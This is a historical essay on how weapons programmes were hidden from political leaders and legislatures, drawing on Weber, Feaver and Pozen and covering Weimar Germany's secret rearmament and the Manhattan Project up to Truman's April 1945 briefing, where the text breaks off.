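# How new military technologies were kept secret from political leaders: historical cases

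## How leaders can be kept from knowing about weapons they answer for

Governments have repeatedly developed weapons, and methods of breaking other countries' codes, without telling some of the people who had a constitutional right to decide about them. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, about two weeks after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president. Historians have found similar cases in democracies and dictatorships from the 1920s onward. Many of these cases are still disputed, because the archival records look much the same whether a leader was never told or was told and later denied it.

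A political authority is a person or body with the constitutional right to decide on a matter or oversee it, such as a head of government, a cabinet or a legislature. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes this right as a nested delegation, in which the public delegates the power to govern to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Civilians remain in charge even where officers know far more than they do. But ministers cannot exercise this right, even badly, over a weapon they have never heard of.

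### Who withholds from whom

Often the head of government withholds the information. A prime minister may tell two trusted ministers about a new weapon but not the rest of the cabinet, or a president may keep it from the vice president and the legislature. The leader is then well informed, but the people and institutions that share the leader's authority, check it or may inherit it lose control over the weapon.

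In other cases, an intelligence agency or the armed services withhold information from the head of government, who keeps approving budgets, treaties and war plans without knowing what is in them.

Intelligence agencies sometimes work with a foreign service and keep the work secret from their own government. According to a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, Swiss intelligence knew for years that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was behind Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and did not tell the cabinet. An agency in that position has to satisfy a foreign partner as well as its own ministers.

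Sometimes the leader would rather not know. The American legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, cites the CIA's doctrine of plausible deniability, under which the agency ran covert operations so that the United States could credibly deny its part if anyone discovered them. Leaders can use the same arrangement to credibly say they did not know. Nobody has deceived the leader in such a case, but the arrangement may well deceive parliament and the voters.

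One programme can fit several of these descriptions, and the remedy depends on which apply. For example, stricter reporting to the prime minister will not inform the cabinet if the prime minister is withholding the information.

### The tools of secrecy

Suppose that a navy is building a torpedo that no existing sonar can hear. It has five main ways of keeping the project quiet.

Classification is the formal marking of information as secret, with legal limits on who may see it. For example, if a navy stamps drawings "top secret", a draughtsman who shows them to a reporter can go to prison. The American system grew out of presidential orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, Roosevelt issued the first in March 1940 under a 1938 statute about the security of military installations, and nothing in the statute's legislative history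 suggests that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set uniform rules for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying information.

Under the need-to-know rule, people learn only what their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A project office could refuse to tell a torpedo's range to an admiral who has the highest clearance but commands supply ships. Under the 2009 order, according to The IT Law Wiki, a reader must show eligibility, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, though agencies may waive the last condition for former presidents and historians. An official close to the programme often decides who needs to know, so the rule can keep information from superiors as well as subordinates.

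Compartmentation divides a secret into parts, each with its own list of people allowed to know it. For example, a finance minister might be allowed to know a torpedo's cost but not its purpose. American special access programmes have stricter access rules than ordinary secrets at the same classification level. Pozen cites a 1997 report by a congressional commission on secrecy that described "unacknowledged" or "black" programmes, whose existence is itself classified.

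A cover story is a false explanation of something outsiders can see. For example, a navy might hang a sign reading "Fisheries Laboratory" on the gate of its test range. Off-budget funding is money for a programme that is not listed under the programme's name in the budget a legislature votes on. For example, parliament might approve money for dredging harbours, and the navy might spend a tenth of it on a secret torpedo.

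Classification, need-to-know rules and compartmentation keep information from people who ask for it. Cover stories and disguised budget lines prevent the question from being asked, since a member of parliament who has read that a project is for harbour dredging has no reason to ask about torpedoes.

### Weber: secrecy as a source of power

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why officials behave this way in *Bureaucracy*. He compared the political master to a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master was a people voting in referendums, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. Officials, he argued, add to the advantage of their training by hiding what they know and intend. Weber granted that some of this secrecy has a sound reason, since diplomats can negotiate in public only to a very limited extent and armies must conceal their most important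 measures, especially as those measures become more technical. But he held that officials fanatically defend the "office secret" well beyond these areas, because a parliament is powerless when it is poorly informed.

Weber's *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918) argues that the power of officials rests on specialist knowledge, which comes from training, and on what Weber called *Dienstwissen*, the facts of a case that only people inside the official apparatus can reach. A deputy can make up for a lack of training by consulting an outside specialist, but the facts of the case are harder to get because they are protected by official secrecy. New weapons make both problems worse, since the few people who understand the technology may all be working on it and sworn to secrecy.

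Weber called it a scandal that hundreds of people had known about confidential wartime questions, including submarine warfare, and that versions of the discussions had reached the press. For military-technical secrets, he proposed a small parliamentary committee bound to confidentiality. He also wanted parliament to have the right to call for files, inspect on the spot and question officials under oath. A minority of members, perhaps one hundred, would be able to invoke this right so that a majority could not block an inquiry. He expected parliament to use the power rarely, but thought its existence would make department heads account for their actions.

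The theory fits officials better than it fits a prime minister who hides a weapon from the cabinet, but it can cover both. *Official Secrets*, by the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006), quotes a passage in which Weber describes a party leader's cabinet keeping official secrets to itself, away from both its opponents and its own office-seeking followers. Weber also did not think that officials always win, since a monarch could replace obstructive ones with others who were waiting for promotion. But he judged an absolute monarch to be in one sense weaker than a constitutional king, because the absolute monarch depends on the bureaucracy alone for information, while the constitutional king hears at least some public criticism of the experts. If that is right, rulers who silence their critics should know less about their own armies.

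### Feaver: when an agent hides things from a principal

Weber took officials' appetite for secrecy more or less as given. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, offers a way to ask when they will act on it. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, explains the book at length. Feaver borrows a model from economics in which a principal holds authority and an agent acts on the principal's behalf, usually with better information. For example, a car owner (the principal) cannot tell which repairs the car needs, and the mechanic (the agent) profits from recommending the expensive ones.

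Feaver calls it "working" when the military diligently does what civilians want and "shirking" when it does not. By this definition, a service that labours for ten years on a weapon its government did not want has shirked. Civilians want protection from enemies, but they also want to make the key decisions in substance as well as in name, and to choose which decisions to leave to officers. Officers who conceal a weapon take away that last choice, because they have decided for the minister that the minister has no decision to make. Feaver holds that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong", so it is no defence that the officers may be right about the weapon.

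Whether officers shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', whether they expect civilians to find out, and whether they expect punishment if civilians do. Punishment was automatic in earlier principal-agent models, but Feaver dropped this assumption because armies have their own coercive power and attempts to punish them have set off coups. Civilians can find out through what he calls "police patrols", such as audits, hearings and compulsory reports, and "fire alarms", which are third parties like journalists, think tanks and rival services that notice misconduct and complain about it. Secrecy weakens both, because auditors cannot examine an account they do not know about and rival services cannot complain about a programme they have never heard of.

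Feaver wrote against Samuel Huntington's 1957 argument that professional officers willingly submit to civilians, who in return give them autonomy in military matters. The historian Richard Kohn objected that this bargain reduces civilian control over military affairs. A minister who respects the officers' autonomy stops asking what they are doing. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the individual armed services to Feaver's model.

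The model has gaps that matter for secret weapons. Feaver limited it to countries whose armed forces accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this limit, arguing that civilians and soldiers bargain wherever civilian government is more than a front. The model also assumes that principals want information, but a president who has arranged deniability benefits from the agent's silence. It does cover leaders who keep secrets themselves, because under nested delegation a prime minister is parliament's agent as well as the army's principal.

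### Pozen: deep and shallow secrets

A minister who is not allowed to read a file can protest, threaten to resign or ask the prime minister, but only if the minister knows it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction between shallow and deep secrets for private law in 1988. Pozen illustrates it with an employee whose boss has held a closed meeting about her work. The secret is shallow if she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said, and deep if she has no idea that it took place.

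Pozen argues that secrets inside a government can't simply be sorted into deep and shallow, because many people hold parts of a secret and many others have a claim to it. The same programme may be a shallow secret to the cabinet and a deep one to parliament. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways, which he illustrates with an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister.

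*How many people know.* Each added person is another possible leak and another possible objector.

How well a secret keeps depends partly on what sort of people know it. If only CIA officers know, they share a training and a habit of silence. Including a few Justice Department lawyers would make the secret harder to keep, out of proportion to their number, because their job is to enforce the law and assassination is illegal.

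Outsiders may know nothing about a secret, know only that something is being hidden, or know its outline and where to ask for the rest. Published rules on secrecy help only if they give people fair notice of the kind of thing the government is hiding.

*How soon they know.* People who learn of the plot the day after the killing are too late to influence it, so the secret still counts as deep.

A secret is deep if a small group of officials in similar positions hides its existence so well that outsiders cannot learn of it, check it or influence it. The American intelligence budget is a fairly shallow secret because everyone knows it exists and members of Congress can see it.

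The measures still depend on how one describes the secret. Pozen gives the example of the atomic bomb. In wartime everybody assumed that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one of them was nuclear. Claims about what leaders knew have the same problem. A politician who "knew of the project" may have known only that a large military plant was being built somewhere.

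Pozen accepts that secrecy can protect a country from its enemies and let officials debate freely. He finds deep secrecy much harder to defend on those grounds, because it also shuts out the people who might have spotted a mistake. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points out that shallow secrets can also hide illegal conduct, and Pozen allows that some deep secrets may be benign. A secret's depth is therefore a better guide to how much control outsiders have lost than to whether anyone has done wrong.

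### The reasons officials give

Officials and leaders who withhold information have usually given one or more of five reasons, each with consequences that one can look for in a particular case.

- They fear leaks. If so, they should exclude people according to how likely those people are to talk, and should tell them once a leak would no longer do damage. The explanation looks weak where thousands of contractors knew and the prime minister did not.
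- The programme breaks a law or a treaty. Pozen expects illegal programmes to be deeper secrets than legal ones, other things being equal. A leader who knows of the breach also becomes answerable for it.
- They expect political opposition. Here the people left out should be those with the power and the inclination to stop the programme, whatever their record of discretion.
- They distrust a particular leader. The silence should then begin and end with that leader's time in office, and a successor should get a briefing.
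- They want to protect a budget. Feaver lists inflated estimates of threats and costs among the likeliest forms of shirking, and a service that exaggerates has cause to hide the figures that would correct it.

Fear of leaks is the most respectable of the five, and for that reason the one to accept last.

### What the evidence can support

Historians can study only the secrets that came out. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people using the American Freedom of Information Act have difficulty requesting records they don't know exist. The known cases probably over-represent programmes that were large, left many records, ended in scandal or belonged to states that open their archives. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an official who briefs a minister properly causes no scandal and few people write about it. Historians can therefore use the cases to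 study how concealment works, but not to estimate how common it is.

Testimony is also unreliable, because leaders have a motive to claim ignorance when they face blame and knowledge when they want credit for a successful weapon. Officials may insist that they briefed the leader, which spreads the responsibility, or that they acted alone, which protects a patron. People who wanted deniability probably preferred to talk rather than write, so a missing document proves little. Even a written record of a briefing does not show how much the leader understood, as Weber's remark about the dilettante suggests. The most useful evidence is usually a paper that someone wrote at the time without expecting outsiders to read it, or an admission that damages the person who makes it.

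## Germany's secret rearmament and the Reichstag, 1920–1933

In the 1920s the German army and navy secretly worked on weapons that the Versailles peace treaty forbade. The evidence is unusually good for the period, because the Allies captured the navy's files in 1945 and lawyers at the Nuremberg trials questioned an admiral and a former minister under oath about who had approved the work. Nobody seriously disputes that the armed services broke the treaty. The dispute is over whether officers deceived the civilian leaders of the Weimar Republic (Germany's parliamentary democracy from 1919 to 1933) or whether those leaders helped them deceive the Reichstag, the national parliament.

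### The forbidden weapons

Junge's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school* lists the main terms of the 1919 treaty: a professional army of at most 100,000 men, with no air force, tanks or submarines. The army, known as the Reichswehr, also could not research or make chemical weapons. Vandenbroeck counts three small official sites for gas work in 1925, all in or near Berlin.

These weapons had changed how the First World War was fought. In 1917 German submarines sank so much shipping that Britain feared for its food supply. Tanks could cross trenches and wire that had stopped infantry for years. Aircraft had gone from scouting to bombing. According to an article of the period that Vandenbroeck quotes, combining them with gas would give "tremendous power". An army without these weapons would fall further behind every year, because its officers could not practise with them or learn to defend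 against them.

Civilians could follow this reasoning. Karl Severing, a leading Social Democrat, told the Reichstag in January 1928 that armoured cruisers were of very little value, even for defence, as long as Germany could not build U-boats and aircraft. He was arguing against the cruiser at the time because of its cost. The record of the International Military Tribunal (1948) at Nuremberg reproduces the speech.

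### Three bases in Soviet Russia

The Reichswehr practised with the forbidden weapons in Soviet Russia, where Allied inspectors could not go. Both countries wanted to overturn Poland's borders, and the Soviets also wanted German engineering and staff training. Speidel, an air officer who had served in both the Berlin ministry and Russia, described the work in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953). The memoir's editor dates the first secret talks in Berlin to September 1921. A front company called GEFU, with offices in Berlin and Moscow, then helped build up Soviet arms factories and bought artillery shells that Germany could neither make at home nor get from the Allies.

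The flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, was the first of three bases. *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007) dates it from 1924 to October 1933, when the Germans withdrew. It trained about 120 fighter pilots, and Speidel's editor judged aviation the largest and most successful part of the German-Soviet cooperation. The Kama tank school, near Kazan on the Volga, dates from 1926, but its first German tanks arrived only in 1929. These were six 23-ton tanks with 75-millimetre guns and three 12-ton tanks with 37-millimetre guns. About thirty German officers took courses there. At Tomka, further down the Volga, German and Soviet specialists tested poison gas from 1928, including ways to spray it from aircraft.

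Nine tanks and 120 pilots were too few to fight a war, but the bases gave Germany instructors and tested designs, which take years to produce. The historian Ian Johnson attributes the outbreak of the Second World War in significant part to the Soviet-German partnership, including this early period.

### What presidents and chancellors knew about Russia

Chancellor Joseph Wirth knew about the army's secret dealings with Soviet Russia almost from the start. According to Speidel's editor, Wirth authorised General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, to meet the Soviet negotiator Karl Radek in February 1922. Radek asked for German help with Soviet arms factories and officer training, and raised the possibility of a Russian attack on Poland.

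President Friedrich Ebert had received at least a warning by the summer of 1922. On 15 July Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, who soon became ambassador in Moscow, sent Ebert and Wirth a memorandum in which he argued that even the appearance of a military tie to Russia would push Britain back toward France. In September Wirth passed it to Seeckt, who replied that anyone who thought the new German-Soviet treaty a mistake was unfit to represent Germany in Moscow. Brockdorff-Rantzau went anyway. He seems to have come to share Seeckt's view, and he probably had an official part in the work of the army's Moscow office.

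The editor had no doubt that the chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers of the decade before 1933 had all been told about the military side of the policy toward Russia. On this reading, Seeckt was carrying out a policy that the government protected. This helps explain why the cooperation continued after his fall in 1926, when a general's private project would probably have ended.

The files do not support this conclusion. The editor was writing before the German records of the 1920s were available, and the army had systematically destroyed most of its papers on the subject as it went along.

 

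"Initiated" is also imprecise. A foreign minister might have known that officers were talking to Moscow without knowing that pilots were training at Lipetsk. Seeckt did not confide easily, and Vogelsang (1954) writes that he deliberately kept the army at a distance from Ebert.

People outside this circle knew much less. Admiral Erich Raeder, who headed the navy from 1928, testified at Nuremberg that ministers of Prussia, the largest German state, had complained to the chancellor that the defence minister was exceeding his powers. According to Raeder, the national government had already approved the measures. The Reichstag learned of the military's secret work in Russia from the newspapers.

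### Scheidemann's speech, December 1926

The *Manchester Guardian* published an article on Germany's military links with Russia early in December 1926. On 9 December the Social Democratic paper *Vorwärts* followed with "Soviet Grenades for German Guns", according to a history excerpted by Far Outliers (2024). Dockers at Stettin had also told the Social Democrats that freighters were bringing shells from Russia, and admitted taking extra pay to keep quiet.

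Philipp Scheidemann, who had led the republic's first government, raised the story in the Reichstag on 16 December, where parliamentary immunity protected him from prosecution. He described the arms purchases and the army's ties to right-wing groups, and demanded the resignation of Otto Gessler, the defence minister. The press cable *Crisis in Reichstag*, held by Papers Past, reports cries of "knave" and "traitor" and a walkout by the Nationalists.

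Much of what Scheidemann said was right. Speidel's editor checked the speech against later knowledge and found correct or half-correct statements about GEFU, the officers involved, the financing and a contract with the aircraft maker Junkers. But Scheidemann was vague about arming abroad, except for the munitions ships. The deputies now knew that a secret existed, which made it shallower in Pozen's terms, but they still had little idea of what happened at the bases.

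The Reichstag did not pursue Scheidemann's allegations. The Waimate Daily Advertiser (1926) reported that Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to answer in detail and complained that Scheidemann had raised past events before the government had time to investigate them. If Speidel's editor is right about what chancellors knew, Marx's reply was evasive. Wirth, by then out of office, defended the policy as protection for Germany's frontier with Poland. The Communists denied that the Soviet Union had any dealings with the Reichswehr, and much of the debate turned into a quarrel between them and the Social Democrats.

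The government fell the next day, but its successor was friendlier to the army. According to Weimarer Republik's *January 1927*, the Nationalists had voted against Marx in the hope of getting into office. They joined his new cabinet on 29 January, and Gessler kept his post. On 31 January the Allied commission that supervised German disarmament withdrew. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic* notes that the speech had turned moderate parties as well as the right against the Social Democrats, because the moderate parties also rejected the treaty. In Feaver's terms, the fire alarm had worked, but most of the principals (the politicians) sympathised with the agent (the army). Speidel's editor found that the debate changed the pace of the army's Russian policy and little else.

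### Captain Lohmann's fund

The navy also kept secrets, some of them even from its own commander. In early 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, a transport specialist, took charge of the navy's "black" funds. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study based largely on captured naval documents and cabinet records, traces about $30 million in off-budget money. At least $25 million came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Another $2.5 million was the navy's share of money that the Reichstag had approved during the French occupation of the Ruhr, and the rest came from smaller diversions.

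Admiral Paul Behnke, the navy's commander, and Gessler trusted Lohmann and seem to have given him a free hand. A single inspector, whom Lohmann had picked, audited the accounts but had no authority to question what the money was for.

Lohmann spent some of the money on sound military research. He subsidized a submarine design bureau that three German shipyards ran in the Netherlands, and a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz linked it to naval headquarters. In 1926 he arranged for a yard in Cadiz, Spain, to build one of the bureau's designs. The boat's torpedo tubes eliminated the large air bubble that normally gave away a submarine's position when it fired. Lohmann also bought an aircraft company to test supposedly commercial planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers, and financed Severa, a flying service that trained a dozen young naval officers a year.

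From about 1926 Lohmann tried to refill the shrinking fund through business ventures. One company hoped to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another to make motor fuel from potatoes. The Berliner Bacon Company set out to take the British bacon market from the Danes, partly because its fast refrigerator ships could carry troops in wartime. The bacon company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

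Lohmann's funding of Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film producer, led to his downfall. He wanted the company to make patriotic films and to provide cover for spies in countries where Germany could not post a naval attaché. Phoebus had a capital of about $1 million, and between 1924 and 1927 he gave it more than $2.5 million in five grants. His superiors knew of only one of these, a bank loan in March 1926 that the government guaranteed. To get their signatures, Lohmann told them that a film-stock maker, Lignose, would bear any loss, although he had promised Lignose in writing that it would not have to pay. In 1927 he himself signed guarantees for two more loans in the name of the Reich.

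Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, exposed the subsidies on 8 and 9 August 1927, after a disgruntled former Phoebus director talked to him. Wenkel thought the navy was paying for right-wing propaganda and did not discover the weapons projects. But he named the Berliner Bankverein, the bank through which Lohmann paid for most of his projects, and anyone who investigated it could have uncovered nearly all of them.

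### From the navy's secret to the cabinet's

Once the cabinet learned what Lohmann had been doing, it set about hiding his activities. It suspended him and opened an inquiry, but it also pressured the *Tageblatt*, which silenced Wenkel. Marx asked party leaders to keep quiet. Lohmann escaped a court-martial, partly because investigators found that he had taken nothing for himself and partly because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations. He retired on a reduced pension.

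The Reichstag still had to approve the money to repay the Phoebus loans. To prepare for the vote, the cabinet announced that Gessler and the navy's commander, Hans Zenker, would resign. In his letter, Gessler gave ill health and a personal blow of fate as his reasons, according to Time's *Foreign News*. Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, was the only speaker in the debate to charge that Lohmann had broken the treaty, and he was right about the submarine in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping to arm it for an attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream press ignored him.

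The CIA study found no sign in German Foreign Office files that British or French diplomats had raised the affair, and concluded that London and Paris had more likely ignored it than missed it. Raeder recalled an Allied inspector telling the Germans in 1925 that they had not said "a single word of truth". If the Allies already suspected deception, fear of foreign discovery is a weaker explanation for withholding information from the Reichstag. Raeder agreed at Nuremberg that domestic politics was one reason for the navy's secrecy.

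The cabinet also created a "Supervisory Commission for the Secret Tasks of the Armed Forces" to approve every secret project. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. The navy put its diverted money into a special "B" budget under an officer who could not start projects himself.

Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in June 1928, with Severing as interior minister. Severing asked the new defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, for a full account of the secret budgets. On 18 October the heads of the army and navy described the budgets to the cabinet, said that it now knew everything and promised no further violations without its knowledge. Severing testified that the sum was 5.5 to 6 million marks, which seemed to him a trifle, and that he therefore accepted "a certain political responsibility". As a Social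 Democrat whom the Nazis had persecuted, Severing had little reason to invent this admission, but he was recalling the meeting almost eighteen years later and had an interest in making the sums sound small.

### Control or complicity

The new arrangements gave ministers some control. Groener dissolved Severa in the summer of 1928 and signed the agreement for its replacement himself so that he could supervise it. According to Raeder, the government let the navy build one model of each useful aircraft type but forbade it to stockpile aircraft. The CIA study found no further abuse on Lohmann's scale, even though secret spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

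Those figures also cast doubt on what the cabinet was told. The study's $1.7 million was about 7 million marks at the exchange rate of the time and appears to cover the navy alone, but Severing remembered a smaller sum for both services. He may have misremembered, or the two figures may cover different things, but the cabinet relied on the officers for its numbers. Two of the four members of the supervisory commission were the officers it supervised. Groener could also report directly to President Paul von Hindenburg instead of informing the cabinet, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Der neue Reichswehrminister Wilhelm Groener (links) mit seinem Vorgänger Otto Gessler*.

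The Reichstag gained nothing from the commission, which had no deputies on it, unlike the committee that Weber had proposed. In November 1928, Time reported, Müller was preparing to vote in public against a cruiser that the treaty allowed. His cabinet had accepted the illegal budgets in private a month earlier, so voters could judge him only on the cruiser.

The ministers had gained some control over the officers by agreeing to keep their secret, but exposure would now have ruined the ministers too. At Nuremberg the prosecution accused Raeder of acting without the government's knowledge, and his lawyer called Severing to show that the government had known. Severing's evidence largely supports the defence for the period after October 1928, but it does not cover Lohmann's years, when even the navy's commander did not know about some of the projects.

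The supervision of secret spending depended on ministers who wanted to limit the programme. According to a naval history that prosecutors read out at Nuremberg, reproduced by PHDN, the services dropped outside supervision under Hitler, apart from the audit office's inspections. The special budget grew greatly, and Raeder gained "far-reaching independence" in building up the fleet.

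## The Manhattan Project, Congress and Truman, 1941–1945

The secrecy around the American atomic bomb came from the president, whereas in Weimar Germany officers began much of the secret weapons work and ministers later helped to hide it. Franklin Roosevelt chose the few people who could know about the bomb, and he left out most of his cabinet, almost all of Congress and eventually his own vice president, Harry Truman. Truman succeeded him on 12 April 1945, less than four months before a bomb built by the Manhattan Project, the army's atomic weapons programme, destroyed Hiroshima.

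### Roosevelt's small group

On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House that British scientists thought a uranium bomb was feasible. Roosevelt told Bush to speed up American research and to discuss policy only with Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall and the chemist James Conant.

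Roosevelt put little about the project in writing. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he demanded "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, and officials came to apply this even to the project's existence. Three months later he approved full-scale production by writing "VB OK FDR" on a covering letter. When Bush once asked whether to bring in the navy secretary, Roosevelt gave him a strange smile and said, "No, I guess not, not now," according to Wellerstein's *FDR and the bomb* (2016).

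Roosevelt kept some things from this group too. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, he and Winston Churchill agreed in writing that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". According to Wellerstein, no American official knew of this agreement until June 1945, after Roosevelt had died. A few days after signing it, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should drop the bomb on Japan or only threaten to. Bush, who did not know about the agreement, answered that the question needed very careful discussion but could wait. Neither Roosevelt nor Truman ever held that discussion.

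Truman replaced Wallace as vice president in January 1945, and Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb. No known record explains why. Truman had no duties in the project, so the need-to-know rule formally justified excluding him, but Roosevelt had included Wallace from the start. Roosevelt may have distrusted Truman, but Stimson began to tell Truman about the bomb within hours of Roosevelt's death, so it seems unlikely that anyone had planned to keep it from him as president. Perhaps Truman was outside Roosevelt's circle and nobody prepared for the succession, although Roosevelt was visibly ill. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, took back the reports after Roosevelt read them so that only one set existed. A successor would have found very little in the White House files.

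### How the army paid for the bomb

The American Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, and the atomic bomb cost about $2 billion. At first, officials paid for it with money Congress had approved for other purposes. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who covers Congress, explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that the army received money for its Corps of Engineers and spent some of it on the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described a second source, an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". Its official purpose was to get modern equipment to the armed forces faster.

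By 1944 officials feared Germany was ahead, and they no longer thought diverted money was enough. Stimson, Marshall and Bush met privately with three leaders of the House of Representatives, Speaker Sam Rayburn, Democratic majority leader John McCormack and Republican minority leader Joseph Martin. They asked for money and for the leaders' help in hiding it and discouraging questions. Rayburn had never heard of Bush, but Marshall's presence made a strong impression.

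Senators Alben Barkley, Elmer Thomas, Styles Bridges and Wallace White attended a second meeting. One was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and warned not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never come across the word "fission" before.

Congress then approved $800 million under "expediting production" in a military spending bill. Edmondson read the debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the line. Rayburn helped keep the project secret. He later told a historian that he had once seen one of the seven informed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

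Captain Lohmann needed only an admiral who trusted him and an auditor with no power to ask questions. The American arrangement had a better claim to legitimacy, because leaders of both parties in both chambers had agreed to it. But these leaders had to take the army's word for what the money would buy, and more than 500 other members voted on the bill without knowing that it funded a secret project.

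### What officials told Congress and what they wrote to each other

Patterson wrote his memorandum for Stimson on 25 February 1945 and had no reason to expect legislators to read it. He reported that the project employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress had heard about it from their constituents, who passed on rumours of great waste and expensive housing. The members were growing restless because they could "find out nothing officially". Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion and was most important to winning the war, but he had declined to answer several other questions.

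Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, was the most persistent of the restless members of Congress. He sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations and paid for his own trips to inspect army sites. In early 1944 he had insisted on visiting the project, but Patterson had talked him out of it. On 23 February 1945 Engel wrote to Stimson that he had heard the work involved "breaking down the atom" and that "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin", stories he found far-fetched. He threatened to fight the project's budget and air the rumours in public unless Stimson told him what the project was.

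Patterson and Groves met Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, the next day. Patterson scolded Engel for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. He told the three men that he did not know what the project was, but that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it. Either Patterson, who released much of the money, could not have explained what it was for, or he was deceiving members of an appropriations committee. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation.

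Taber and Wigglesworth suggested that Patterson show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson to gain time, because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives of outstanding discretion to tour the main sites.

Engel backed down, and Roosevelt eventually approved a visit by Engel and a few colleagues to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt died before the visit took place and that Truman had to approve it again. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson has learned to be wary of Groves's stories, and she found no record of what Engel thought.

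Edmondson noticed a similar difference in tone in the papers on the 1944 meetings. Officials spoke to legislators with great deference about Congress as an equal branch of government, but in private they treated the meetings as a chore they had to do because they needed money. Groves was not entirely frank with Truman either. In April 1945 he wrote that members of Congress who had passed on constituents' questions had been "most cooperative" in accepting that security prevented an answer. He did not mention Engel, who had threatened an investigation in front of him two months earlier.

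Officials gave military security as their reason for the secrecy. Wellerstein argues that the project's leaders also feared Congress itself, because it could have cut the funds or forced a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the bomb probably could not have stopped the project. Patterson's memorandum supports this, since he worried about rumours spreading but spent most of his effort on getting an appropriation past a critic.

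### Senator Truman and the plant at Pasco

From 1941 Truman chaired a Senate committee that investigated waste in defence spending. In June 1943 his staff began to ask about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building its Hanford plutonium plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman (President of the United States, 1945-1953)*, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone.

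They spoke by telephone on 17 June. In the transcript in *Truman* (2005), Stimson says that the plant is part of a very important secret development and claims that no more than three people anywhere, himself included, know what it is. This was untrue, since Roosevelt's policy group alone had five members besides the president. Truman stopped him, saying "You don't need to tell me anything else", and agreed to drop the matter if Stimson took full responsibility.

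From then on the bomb was at most a shallow secret to Truman, because he knew that something important was going on at Pasco. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a federal judge in Washington State and a former senator, that he had heard the land was for a plant to make a secret weapon that would cause a terrific explosion. The Department of Energy's statement that Truman did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died is therefore too strong. But there is no evidence that he knew the weapon was an atomic bomb or how soon it would be ready.

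The committee did not give up entirely. Patterson recalled that it had once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department had refused. Stimson had been courteous on the telephone, but in his diary in March 1944 he called Truman a nuisance and untrustworthy. Truman had kept quiet in public, though he had put a military secret in a letter to a friend.

### The briefing of 25 April

On the evening of 12 April, just after Truman was sworn in, Stimson told him about a new explosive of great power but gave no details. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, James Byrnes, whom Truman soon made secretary of state, described the bomb as a weapon that would let the United States dictate the terms for ending the war. On 24 April Stimson asked for a meeting. In the *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), he said he had not pressed the matter because of the strain on the new president,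 but that the weapon affected all his thinking about foreign relations.

Groves came in by a back door the next day so that reporters would not see him. He had described the project in a paper of more than twenty pages, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He wrote that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August, without a full-scale test, and a second before the end of the year. The plutonium bomb had a more complicated design and would need a test in July. If the test succeeded, the army could drop one every ten days from late August. The target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

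Groves also listed the factories, the uranium deals and the seven members of Congress who knew about the project, which had spent nearly $1.5 billion by the end of March. He warned that Soviet diplomats and spies had been trying since early 1943 to find out about the work, and said that army intelligence and the Federal Bureau of Investigation were watching them.

Stimson brought his own three-page paper on the long-term danger. He called the bomb the most terrible weapon in history, warned that it might destroy modern civilisation, and predicted that other countries would eventually build it.

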